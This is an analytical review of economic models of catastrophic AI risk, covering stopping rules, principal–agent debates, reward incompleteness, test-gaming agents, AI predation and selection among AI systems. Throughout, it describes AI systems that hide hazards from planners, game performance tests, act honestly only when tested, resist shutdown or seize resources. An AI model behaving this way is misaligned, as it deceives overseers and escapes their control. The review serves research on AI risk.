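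As a made-up example, suppose the new technology is twice as productive as the old one, μ is 50%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. People discount the future at 5% a year, and the old technology improves at 2%. If the new one improves at 3%, a sector should adopt it only if the yearly damage after a disaster would be less than 1.47 times the sector's output. If it improves at 4.5%, that limit falls to 1.12.

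Twenty years without a disaster would lower μ to 27%. Even if the new technology were still only twice as productive, the limit at 3% growth would rise from 1.47 to 2.15. The planner reasons like the analyst with two hypotheses in the twenty-quiet-years example, and so would let a patient AI system into more dangerous sectors as the system got stronger. Acemoglu and Lensman were writing about other harms, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, which people could plausibly notice and learn from.

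### A hazard that is hidden, and an AI that won't stop

Jones gives misalignment as one reason to worry about extinction, but the AI in his equations has no aims that could drift or be hidden. The stopping model also assumes that the planner knows δ and can switch the AI off at T. Deception could keep the planner from knowing δ, and loss of control could prevent the shutdown. How much these problems matter depends on the numbers, so I vary Jones's example in three ways, keeping growth at 10%.

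In the first case, the hazard starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every ten years as the AI becomes more capable. It averages about 1.1% over the first twenty years, so a planner who believes it is a constant 1% has little reason to change their mind. With log utility, this planner runs the AI for 40 years and expects a 67% chance of survival, but the real chance is 34%. A planner who knew the true hazard would stop after about 14 years, with an 88% chance of survival. With γ = 2, the mistake does almost no harm because the planner stops after 4.5 years, before the hazard reaches 1%.

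That kind of caution helps less against an AI that hides the danger. In the second variation, the hazard is 0.1% a year for twenty years, while the AI is too weak to win, and 10% a year afterwards. The AI's good behaviour convinces the planner that the hazard will always be 0.1%. Even with γ = 2, the planner now runs the AI for almost 27 years and expects a 97% chance of survival, when the real chance is about 50%. I chose these numbers to make the problem easy to see. But under Jones's rule, a lower estimate of δ never makes the planner stop sooner, so an AI that looks safer than it is will tend to run for longer.

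In the third variation, the planner knows that the hazard is 1% but can't be sure of switching the AI off, and failing to do so means extinction. With log utility, forty years of AI has an expected value of 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, compared with 6 for never starting. That gain is small for such a large gamble, and if the chance of failure is above about 10.5%, the best choice jumps from forty years to none. With γ = 2, the threshold is about 1.4%. Jones says he is setting aside how people would shut AI down, which is reasonable in a short paper, but his answer is very sensitive to the chance that the shutdown fails.

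Modellers can restore some of this lost detail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the danger as misalignment and makes it grow with capability. Part of the hazard builds up for as long as a model is in use, and part comes from each advance to a stronger model. Safety research reduces both. Gan uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set the chance of catastrophe at 75% if a lab takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

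Gan then asks whether a regulator could cap the hazard at about 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. By the end, safety research would have to make the AI about 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even if the lab put all its computing power into safety. The cap might therefore be feasible, but only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate, and that productivity is the main unknown. To enforce the cap, outside assessors would also have to observe the hazard itself, and a deceptive AI would try to mislead them.

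### How far the defence goes

An economist could fairly reply that how much risk is worth bearing is a separate question from where the risk comes from. Jones says he wants to show which economic forces matter, not to give an exact answer about whether to stop. Other models can address the source of the risk, as Pinter's does by making the risk depend on choices inside the model.

I think this defence works well for the one-off decision. The expected value of adopting AI is 1 − δ times the value of the future with it, so only the overall probability of extinction matters, and someone who worries about deception can use a higher δ. If they settle on 20%, on Jones's numbers with γ = 2 they should refuse AI that only makes people richer and accept AI that also doubles their lifespans. If they dislike that conclusion, they can see which assumption to dispute. Jones mentions one possibility, that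 the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

The defence is weaker when the source of the risk affects what people can do about it. Jones's paper on spending uses the same δ for terrorists who design a virus with AI's help and for a superintelligence that turns on people on its own. Spending might do a lot to reduce the first risk but very little to reduce the second, if the superintelligence can pass whatever safety tests the money pays for. In Jones's central case, if spending is a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. That makes sense if AI is coming regardless, because there is no point in paying for research that doesn't work. But if someone can still decide whether to build the AI, the failure of safety research is a reason not to build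 it.

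## Principal–agent models that treat misalignment as a known conflict of aims

Economists studied conflicting aims long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who has different aims and whom the principal can't fully watch or control. Shareholders can face this problem when they hire a manager, as can a ruler who appoints a minister. Principal–agent models include the agent's own aims, which are missing from models that represent AI risk only as a yearly chance of extinction. In 2019 a dispute began over whether the principal–agent research had already refuted a well-known account of AI catastrophe.

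### The child king and his advisers

The account was Paul Christiano's, and he expected machine learning to make society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Systems that seek influence would tend to gain it, as corrupt officials do. An automated company might one day disappear with the money, and eventually many systems might fail together, leaving people unable to recover.

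Robin Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is an agency problem, and that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports losses on that scale. One measure of what agents take is the agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond its market reward because the principal can't fully monitor or control it.

A made-up example shows where rents can come from. A worker has an 80% chance of finishing a job if she tries, which costs her the equivalent of $10 in effort, and a 50% chance if she doesn't. Her employer sees only whether the job gets done, so he offers a bonus for success. Trying adds 30 percentage points to her chance of the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $33.33 to make the effort worthwhile. On average she receives $26.67 for $10 worth of effort, and the extra $16.67 is her rent. If she had a 60% chance of success without trying, the employer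 would learn less from the outcome and the rent would be $30.

Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI doubles the value of what people delegate, they lose about twice as much to their agents but still gain overall. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits. Hanson adds that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the predicted rents are modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king would do better by choosing stupid advisers.

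Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, replied with examples of real child monarchs. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* cites Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed and probably killed him, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that agency research in economics deals with places where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. Hanson's conclusion holds only if institutions or rivals can do the same to powerful AI systems.

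A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too, so the examples don't show that a less capable principal is in more danger unless children lost their thrones more often than adults did. Nobody in the discussion had figures for that comparison.

### What agency models take for granted

Two researchers who reviewed the agency literature in 2020, with help from several economists, concluded that it doesn't refute Christiano's scenario and that we can't learn much about the scenario from it. They argued that agency rents are too narrow a measure. Christiano told them he didn't expect unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and then use the accumulated wealth and influence against people. Similarly, an employee who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer causes him a great loss that isn't an agency rent.

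The reviewers also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This weakens Hanson's observation that research hasn't shown smarter agents to be worse, because hardly anyone had looked. A modeller can't test the effect of making an agent smarter if every agent in the model already reasons perfectly.

However, a smarter agent might think of something new to do. Suppose the worker in the example discovers that she can fake a finished job for $1 worth of effort. She collects the bonus every time, and her employer gets nothing for it. He wouldn't offer the bonus if he knew that faking was possible, so the result depends on whether he thought of it, which the modeller decides in advance. The reviewers therefore expected little from models in which the principal overlooks a dangerous action. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said that simple terms in an AI's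 objective would rule out harmful actions, but we can't use an agency model to check whether he has thought of all those actions.

This seems too pessimistic about such models. One reader of the review pointed out that the conclusions of supply and demand models also follow fairly directly from their assumptions, yet economists find those models useful. Another reader, closer to Hanson's view, argued that ordinary workplaces must be full of actions that employers didn't foresee. If agency models fit the evidence well without including such actions, people who think AI is different should show why.

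Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the results of agency models. AI could raise rents by making work harder to monitor, or lower them because developers can copy a good agent cheaply and make the copies compete. In the example, if equally good workers could pay in advance for the job, they would bid up to $16.67 for it and the rent would disappear. After a reader raised this kind of objection, the reviewers stopped claiming that AI agents will get some rents and claimed only that they could.

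Finally, most agency models assume that a court will enforce the contract. The reviewers partly answered Armstrong on this point by arguing that people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. But people would have to notice the problem and still be able to stop, and the verbal case for AI risk gives reasons to doubt both.

Some readers thought the gaps were a reason to build better models, with an agent stronger than its principal and a broader measure of loss. The reviewers agreed at least that economists could usefully study how large AI agents' rents would be. One reader also questioned the comparison with legal contracts, because developers don't need a court to make an AI system follow its reward. The reward already shapes what the system tries to do. On this view, the danger lies in what developers forgot to include in the reward.

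### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have a theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts almost never do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and some of what people want is too hard to describe or check. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

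Measuring one part of a job better can make the whole job go worse. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that, for the same reason, designers of self-driving cars may need to reward speed less than they could. The car also has to learn to cooperate with other drivers, which is harder to reward reliably.

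Human contracts still work fairly well because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might lose her job or have to pay for the damage. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can work out such unwritten terms. They don't think anyone could write them all in advance, because the right terms vary with the setting. In some places the vase is sacred, and in others the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

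They also consider AI systems that act strategically to protect their current goals. They suggest that an AI's willingness to ask people for guidance might show whether it shares their goals, since asking is a greater disadvantage to a misaligned system. However, they note that the system could ask where it already agrees with people and act alone where it doesn't. This is the kind of deception that matters for AI risk, but they describe it only in words and leave modeling it mathematically to others.

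### When a partial goal does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about incomplete goals. In their model, people want more of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. These people give a robot a goal that includes only some of the features, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

One principal–agent model uses the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four features, and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. If it shifts resources evenly from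 diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, its own score rises throughout, while total value first rises to 20, when all four features are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

Ben Garfinkel has observed that since the industrial revolution people have pursued measurable proxies more and more intensively, and life has improved. The first half of the process in this example follows the same pattern.

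The damage stops at 14 only because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is certain, and can be arbitrarily large, under two conditions. First, an extreme enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or bad. Second, something missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough. For example, suppose two features, a and b, can add up to at most zero, and utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), which is −2 when both are zero. A robot that tries only to raise a will lower utility to about −3 if b can fall to −1, and to about −148 if b can fall to −5.

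The theorem improves on the warning to be careful what you wish for. It doesn't depend on how the robot works or whether it seeks power, and a sceptic can see which assumptions to attack. Someone might argue, for example, that law or competition keeps everything people care about above some minimum level. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

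The model also has two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every unmentioned feature alone, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. The other is for people to watch what happens and keep revising the goal. Revision is sure to help only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees that people won't lose.

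Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that revising the robot's goal works only if the robot doesn't interfere. In their model it never does, and people see the true state of the world each time they revise the goal. The model therefore includes misalignment but leaves out deception, which might stop people from noticing that diversity and well-being had started to fall.

### Agents that game their tests

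A model by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements puts misaligned AI agents into a whole economy. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives each firm an amount A of AI capacity, which its AI agent controls. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task and leaves A − b for useful work. At a software company, it might spend b on passing performance tests without delivering the software. It chooses b to maximise

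m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

The agent cares about Π, the firm's profit, and also about f(b), a score for apparent achievement that the owner wouldn't pay for. The score is ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight the agent puts on it and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

Total diversion across all firms, X, raises the probability of a common loss, q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX), after which people keep only a fraction ρ of output. Agents could cause such a loss by damaging systems outside their own firm, and Pinter cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The expected share of profit that survives is m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρq(X). The agent's score isn't multiplied by m(X), because a test it has passed still counts if the firm later loses its income.

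The owner knows what the agent wants and foresees what it will do, but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent's objective never changes. In the basic model, each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk, so it takes both as given.

Markets discourage diversion in this economy, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. When agents divert more, useful AI becomes scarcer and more valuable. Firms also need fewer workers to work alongside it, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable still. But diversion also makes a common loss more likely. Profits are then less likely to survive, so the test score looks better by comparison and agents divert more.

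If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In Pinter's illustration, A = 1, ψ = 0.023 and ξ = 5, and a common loss destroys 99% of output. The table gives the three levels of diversion at which agents' expectations are correct, with the risk and output his formulas imply.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss (1 = no diversion) |
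|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 |

The firms and agents are the same in all three rows, and only their expectations differ. The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in expectations there leads to a larger one. From the top row to the bottom, the value of an extra unit of useful AI rises about fivefold (it would rise about fourfold if wages didn't fall). But the share of profit that agents expect to survive falls from 86% to about 2%, which outweighs the disciplining effect of prices.

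Verbal arguments for AI risk usually go from misaligned aims to bad behaviour in one step, but in Pinter's model that step depends on circumstances. When ψ is below about 0.0167, the agents would like a higher test score but never divert anything, because useful work always benefits them more. Danger can also reinforce itself in the model, since an agent that expects disaster has less reason to protect the business.

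In Pinter's model, diversion could also jump suddenly. Suppose ψ rises slowly and agents start from low diversion. By Pinter's formulas, diversion climbs to about 15% as ψ approaches 0.0272. Just above that value, the low-diversion outcome no longer exists, and the only one left has about 90% diversion. A forecaster who had seen only the gradual rise to 15% would be badly surprised. Lowering ψ back to 0.027 might not help, because the high-diversion outcome survives until ψ falls to about 0.0167. Pinter doesn't model how an economy moves from one outcome to another, so this is a possibility and not a forecast.

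### Too much AI in one place and too little in another

Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. With a single industry, they install too much whenever agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk isn't too strong. Each owner ignores that their combined expansion raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion, and that it adds to the risk everyone shares. In his numerical example, the market installs 1 unit, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

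That fits the common view that competition leads companies to build too much AI too soon. With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose people use software together with devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. The agents at software companies then have more reason to do their real work and divert less, which can outweigh any increase in diversion among device makers.

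In Pinter's example, agents in one industry divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. Slightly more AI in the second industry reduces total diversion and makes people better off. A small government charge on AI capacity in the first industry helps, but the same charge in the second does harm. Charging both industries helps overall because the benefit from the first charge is larger than the harm from the second.

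Pinter tested 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their scores, and a small expansion of the second industry helped in 25 of them. Total diversion fell in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the extra output was worth more than the extra risk. The effect disappears when people can easily substitute one product for the other.

Less diversion does not always mean less danger. If an hour of diverted capacity is ten times as risky in the second industry as in the first, expanding the second industry reduces total diversion but still makes a common loss slightly more likely. Measuring only how often agents misbehave would miss this increase in risk.

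These examples show what can happen, and a government would need good data before using them to set a tax. But it would be hard to discover through a prose argument that more AI in one industry might make the AI in another behave better.

### Tests, controllers and recovery

In one extension, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. This lowers ψ. Pinter finds that firms may buy too much verification, even though some of the benefit goes to others. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. Without common risk, a small cut in verification by every firm would help. With common risk, such a cut could help or hurt. But if firms have chosen the most profitable mix of capacity and verification, moving a little money from capacity to verification makes people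 better off.

In this extension, verification always works as intended. A hidden test reduces the agent's incentive to cheat by a known amount, and the agent doesn't try to detect the tests. An agent that could detect them would work honestly during tests and divert capacity the rest of the time, so owners could spend a lot on verification and gain little.

Another extension puts the agents of many firms under one controller, as might happen if the firms all used the same AI provider. A large controller has more reason to divert because diversion lowers wages, which saves its clients money, but it also has more reason to hold back because diversion endangers all its clients' profits. Concentration therefore increases diversion when diversion barely affects the common risk, and can reduce it when the effect is strong. This complicates Christiano's worry about many systems failing together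 but doesn't answer it, because Pinter's controller still values its clients' profits and cannot seize their assets.

The model also leaves out the possibility, raised in the verbal argument, that people may never recover from a disaster. They always keep some fraction of output after a common loss, and they still own the firms. In a version that runs over many years, a loss of 20% of income leaves households with less to invest in AI. The next year there is less AI capacity, useful AI is more valuable, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%, before rising again as households rebuild. A disaster therefore temporarily improves the agents' behaviour.

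Deception is missing for a different reason. In the bonus example, the employer can't see the worker's effort but can rely on the contract. In Pinter's model, the owner can predict exactly what the agent will do but has no contract that would stop it. A deceptive AI would create both problems at once and also hide its aims. Pinter lists private information as a subject for later research.

Goal drift is easier to add back to the model. Pinter holds ψ fixed, while Ely and Szentes let natural selection change what AI systems pursue. But one can raise ψ step by step and solve Pinter's equations again each time. The jump from 15% to 90% diversion suggests that a slow drift in aims could go almost unnoticed until it had a very large effect.

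### Asking AI systems how risky they are

Pinter asked AI systems for realistic numbers and collected twelve assessments, three each from recent versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, though he couldn't verify exactly which versions had answered. He asked them to consider an imaginary British economy of 10,000 software firms over one year and estimate how strongly agents would value their scores relative to profits, how likely a common loss would be if the agents diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

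The central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 6.5% of capacity if there were no common risk. They put the chance of a common loss at 0.5% to 2.5% if agents diverted 10%, and the share of income that people would keep at 80% to 90%. With these inputs, the model has only one outcome in each case, with diversion of 1% to 6.6% and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of loss. Feedback from the common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. As Pinter says, the low diversion comes mostly from what he put into the calculation. The model adds the finding that, with these inputs, the feedback is weak and there is no second, worse outcome.

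The less likely answers were more worrying. Two of the 36 scenarios the systems also described imply a chance of loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also combined values from the ranges that one GPT response gave. Depending on the values chosen, agents might divert nothing or 28% of capacity, and by his formula 28% means a 63% chance of losing 70% of income. No system proposed that combination, and nobody knows how likely it is.

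The twelve answers are weak evidence even if every system answered honestly. Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among them counts for less than agreement among twelve independent experts. The systems were also estimating the risk from systems like themselves, and an agent that cares about looking good would have a reason to understate how much it diverts. Pinter has no evidence that any of them did so, but his model could not detect it. With the numbers in the first Claude response, agents divert 2% of capacity and the chance of a common loss is 0.2%. If they would actually divert 20%, the chance is about 2%.

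## Models of trade, predation and selection among AI systems

Pinter's AI agents keep one fixed objective, and none is strong enough to rob its owner. Other economists have dropped one restriction or the other and reached opposite conclusions. In two of their models, a superintelligence with its own aims could threaten everything people have but chooses not to. In a third, people end up with nothing, even though the machines are simple and their users can unplug them at any time.

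### The paperclip maker that can't trust its helpers

In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, people tell a superintelligent AI to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The economist Joshua Gans had long felt that something was wrong with this argument, and he described his attempt to formalise it in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017).

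*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a "jungle" economy, where the strong take what they like from the weak. People have strengths from 0 to 1. An AI that builds strength y can take everything that weaker people own, but building strength uses up resources c(y). As a made-up example, suppose people's holdings are equal and add up to 1. If c(y) is 0.3y², each increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, so the AI goes to y = 1 and has 0.7 left for paperclips. If c(y) is y², it stops at y = 0.5, and the stronger half of humanity keep their property.

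Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. The paperclip AI starts with no power, so a power specialist would soon be stronger than its creator and would take the creator's resources too. The paperclip AI foresees this and never creates one. It does create research AIs, because they have no power and would refuse to create a power specialist for the same reason. It must therefore trade for its metal, and people are no worse off.

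Gans argues that the paperclip AI could not rely on giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes, because the specialist would also have to stop once it had finished. If it thought there was any chance that its creator would need it again, it would keep gathering power, using resources that could have become paperclips. Salib (2024) makes a similar argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, without a mathematical model.

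In this model, people are safe because AI systems have an alignment problem of their own. If an AI could improve itself and stay committed to its original goal, the model would again end in catastrophe, and Gans says he can't settle whether that is possible. Omohundro expected capable systems to work hard at this. Safety also depends on the AI foreseeing the danger, and on people foreseeing it too, since they could build a power specialist themselves. Gans is less hopeful about people, and *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) concludes that well-meaning funders of safe AI could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking firms release.

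### Four bargains with a stronger party

Thompson assumes an AI strong enough to control any helpers it creates. He starts with his game about trading for zinc or stealing it, in which people can punish the AI, and then makes people weaker in three steps.

| Case | The AI's payoffs, from best to worst | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Unpunished theft, trade, punished theft | Trades if the punishment is credible |
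| People can flee to a rival AI | Taking everything, skimming, taking what remains after people flee, trade | Skims if patient |
| One AI, no escape | Taking everything, taxing, taking what people make after losing everything, trade | Taxes if patient |
| One chance to take | Stealing a large surplus, trade, ignoring people, robbing people who have little | Pays in advance if patient |

In the first case, people punish a theft only if they lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. The AI knows this, so it trades when the threat of punishment is credible and steals when it isn't. People may therefore put up with small thefts.

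In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to another AI's territory. Suppose that taking everything gives the AI 10 this year and 3 a year afterwards, because people leave. Skimming gives it 6 every year, and trade gives it 2, so it never trades. If a unit of zinc next year is worth δ units today, the AI prefers skimming when

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

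which means that δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

The third case uses the same formula. People can't leave, but if they lose everything they have little reason to produce more, so the AI's later income still falls. Thompson compares a patient AI to an autocrat who taxes his subjects lightly enough to keep them working. He argues that even an AI that enslaved people would provide healthcare and education where these raised output. He expects an AI to be patient because it can have backups and need never die. He also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers suggest, could make them more predatory.

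A long life doesn't guarantee patience, however. In the example, theft gives the AI 4 extra units in the first year and costs it 3 in each later year. If the AI can invest those 4 units at a return above 75% a year, it stays ahead forever. A new AI that is expanding quickly might earn returns that high.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People move first, and they make only enough zinc to live on, which leaves little to steal. Suppose the AI values trade at 5, ignoring people at 4 and robbing them at 1. It will pay now for zinc that people make later if waiting reduces the value of the trade by less than a fifth. Otherwise it ignores them and they stay poor. But the game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI can never take its payment back. An AI that can steal zinc could presumably take back its payment too, and then people would have much less reason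 to accept the deal.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it cares little about the future.

### If people aren't worth taxing

A fourth condition is built into the payoffs, since the monopolist taxes people only because it would earn less after robbing them. Suppose it seizes their mines, land and power stations and runs them with machines. If the machines earn it 5 a year instead of 3, it taxes people only when δ is at least 0.8. If they earn 6 or more, taxing is never the better choice, however patient the monopolist is. At 8, a more patient AI has a stronger reason to steal, because it gives more weight to the extra income in later years.

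Thompson argues that an AI that is better than people at everything would still leave the zinc to them, because its computing power might be more valuable in, say, interstellar engineering. This is the standard argument from comparative advantage, and it works well if keeping people around takes up no resources the AI could use. But people need land and energy. If a mine and the land around it yield 6 in taxes with people there and 8 with machines, the AI does better without the people, even if zinc is their comparative advantage.

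He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them by accident, such as through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, if the agreement was easy enough to make and enforce. But it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI. Neither answer deals with an AI that has no use for human work but wants the land and energy people live on, which is much closer to Bostrom's story.

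### Machines that make slightly too many machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy without needing to assume a superintelligence. Firms buy machines and decide how to divide a fixed supply of electricity among them. Software in each machine divides its output between new machines and goods for people, and copies itself onto every new machine.

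For example, suppose that H thousand machines produce 4H/(H + 1) thousand units of output, that making a new machine takes one unit, and that machines last for one round. People do best with 1,000 machines. These make 2,000 units, of which 1,000 go to people and 1,000 replace the machines, so each machine makes exactly one copy of itself.

Now a copying error produces a few machines that each make 1.01 copies of themselves. If buyers can read the software, the price of these machines can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to give them the electricity to make extra copies, so the faulty machines don't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others, and their number grows by 1% per generation. Their share of all machines could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand in about 700 generations.

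As such machines spread, more machines share the same electricity and each produces less. In the example, the process ends with 3,000 machines that make 3,000 units of output, all of it replacement machines. Total output has risen by half, but none of it goes to people. People still control the electricity, but no firm can buy a machine that would make anything for them.

The main theorem covers the case in between, where buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines the seller's machine produced. Let h be the number of copies a machine makes, a the largest possible error, and G(x) the probability that the error is at most x. Even if buyers destroy every batch with a reading that no efficient machine could have produced, the faulty machines multiply each generation by

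h × G(1 + a − h)

Suppose a is 0.1 and errors close to that limit are rare (I use a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 1.05 copies is caught 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks by about 8% per generation. One that makes 1.01 copies is caught only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by 0.5%. More accurate readings would catch this machine, but unless the readings are perfect, some smaller fault can still spread, so the only stable outcome is the one in which people get nothing.

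The theorem doesn't give a timetable, and the timing would probably matter a great deal to a government. The fastest-growing fault becomes a thousand times more common in about 1,400 generations if a is 0.1, but takes about 138,000 if a is 0.01.

Cowen, who had complained that nobody had a model of AI catastrophe, welcomed this one. In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He also suggested changes that might alter the result, such as letting costs rise as machines multiply and giving people options besides destroying a faulty machine when they detect one.

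The second suggestion seems stronger. Buyers in the model assume that every machine is efficient unless its reading rules that out. If a regulator instead scrapped every batch with a reading above 1.095, even though an efficient machine could produce readings as high as 1.1, machines in the example that make 1.005 copies would lose about 0.5% of their batches and exactly replace themselves. Machines that make more or fewer copies would die out. People would lose about 0.5% of their consumption instead of all of it. The regulator would have to know the pattern of errors well enough to set the cut-off, but the catastrophe in the model depends partly on nobody acting on suspicion.

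### Beer for people

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models an economy without human control. AI agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and they trade with each other to make beer. Each agent sends some of its beer to people and uses the rest to acquire more farms. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution, a short list of written principles. Beer sent to people can't be used to acquire farms, so selection favors agents that give less.

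However, a farm can't make beer alone. Agents read a partner's constitution before they trade, and they can refuse selfish partners. This isn't enough to protect generosity, because a farm that shares its beer but stops refusing selfish partners does no worse. If such farms become common, selfish farms have partners again. Under a stricter rule, farms also refuse anyone who lacks the same rule. Any farm that weakens this rule loses its partners, so a few deviants can't take over a large population.

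But mutations keep happening, and sometimes several happen at once. Suppose the strict farms send half their beer to people. Once more than a third of farms are selfish, the selfish ones grow faster. If every farm becomes selfish, strict farms would have to get back to two-thirds of the population to recover. So the population shifts to selfishness more easily than it shifts back. With ten farms and very rare mutations, strict farms make up only about 0.2% of the population in the long run.

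Chassang proposes a pragmatic rule under which farms share beer and refuse partners only when enough other farms follow it. When farms following the rule are in a minority, they behave selfishly and survive. He tested the rules by having OpenAI's gpt-6-luna make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Trades completed |
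|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't screen theirs | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The strictest rule kept the share higher than simple refusal did, but it blocked so many trades that people got barely more beer. Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it averaged about 6% in the last twenty rounds. This happened because the agents revised their constitutions after every round, and useful notes about seeds gradually replaced or weakened the promises to share, not because the agents turned against people. Chassang deliberately made farms and principles change quickly to save money, so a hundred rounds doesn't correspond to a specific number of years.

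The enforcement rules also assume that agents can read each other's real constitutions. A deceptive agent could show its partners a generous constitution and keep the beer. Chassang suggests that agents might instead judge partners by their actions.

### What divides the models

In Ely and Szentes's economy, people lose everything only when software is copied with errors and buyers can't read it. If buyers can read it, copying errors do no lasting harm. Without copying errors, the good outcome is an equilibrium that nothing disturbs, even if buyers can't read the software. In Chassang's simulation, readable constitutions weren't enough to protect people, because the agents who read them gained nothing from the beer that people received.

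Gans leaves out both problems, since his AI, like Thompson's, has a fixed goal that everyone knows. If Thompson's AI systems varied in greed, the outcome would depend on which AIs are harmed when one of them takes too much. When each AI lives off its own territory, a thief collects 13 units in two years and a taxer collects 12, but after three years the taxer has 18 and the thief has 16, so selection could favour restraint. If many AIs tax the same people, the greediest one gains while the others share the damage.

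A model can include goal drift and opacity, and here including them changes the answer from reassuring to alarming. Ely and Szentes's model still leaves out deception, since a faulty machine in it escapes notice by luck and never tries to look efficient.

### Breeders can look ahead

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, objects that human developers, unlike nature, choose with a purpose. Dogs evolved too, but many breeds are gentle because breeders killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Competition doesn't have to reward danger either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety,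 since people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

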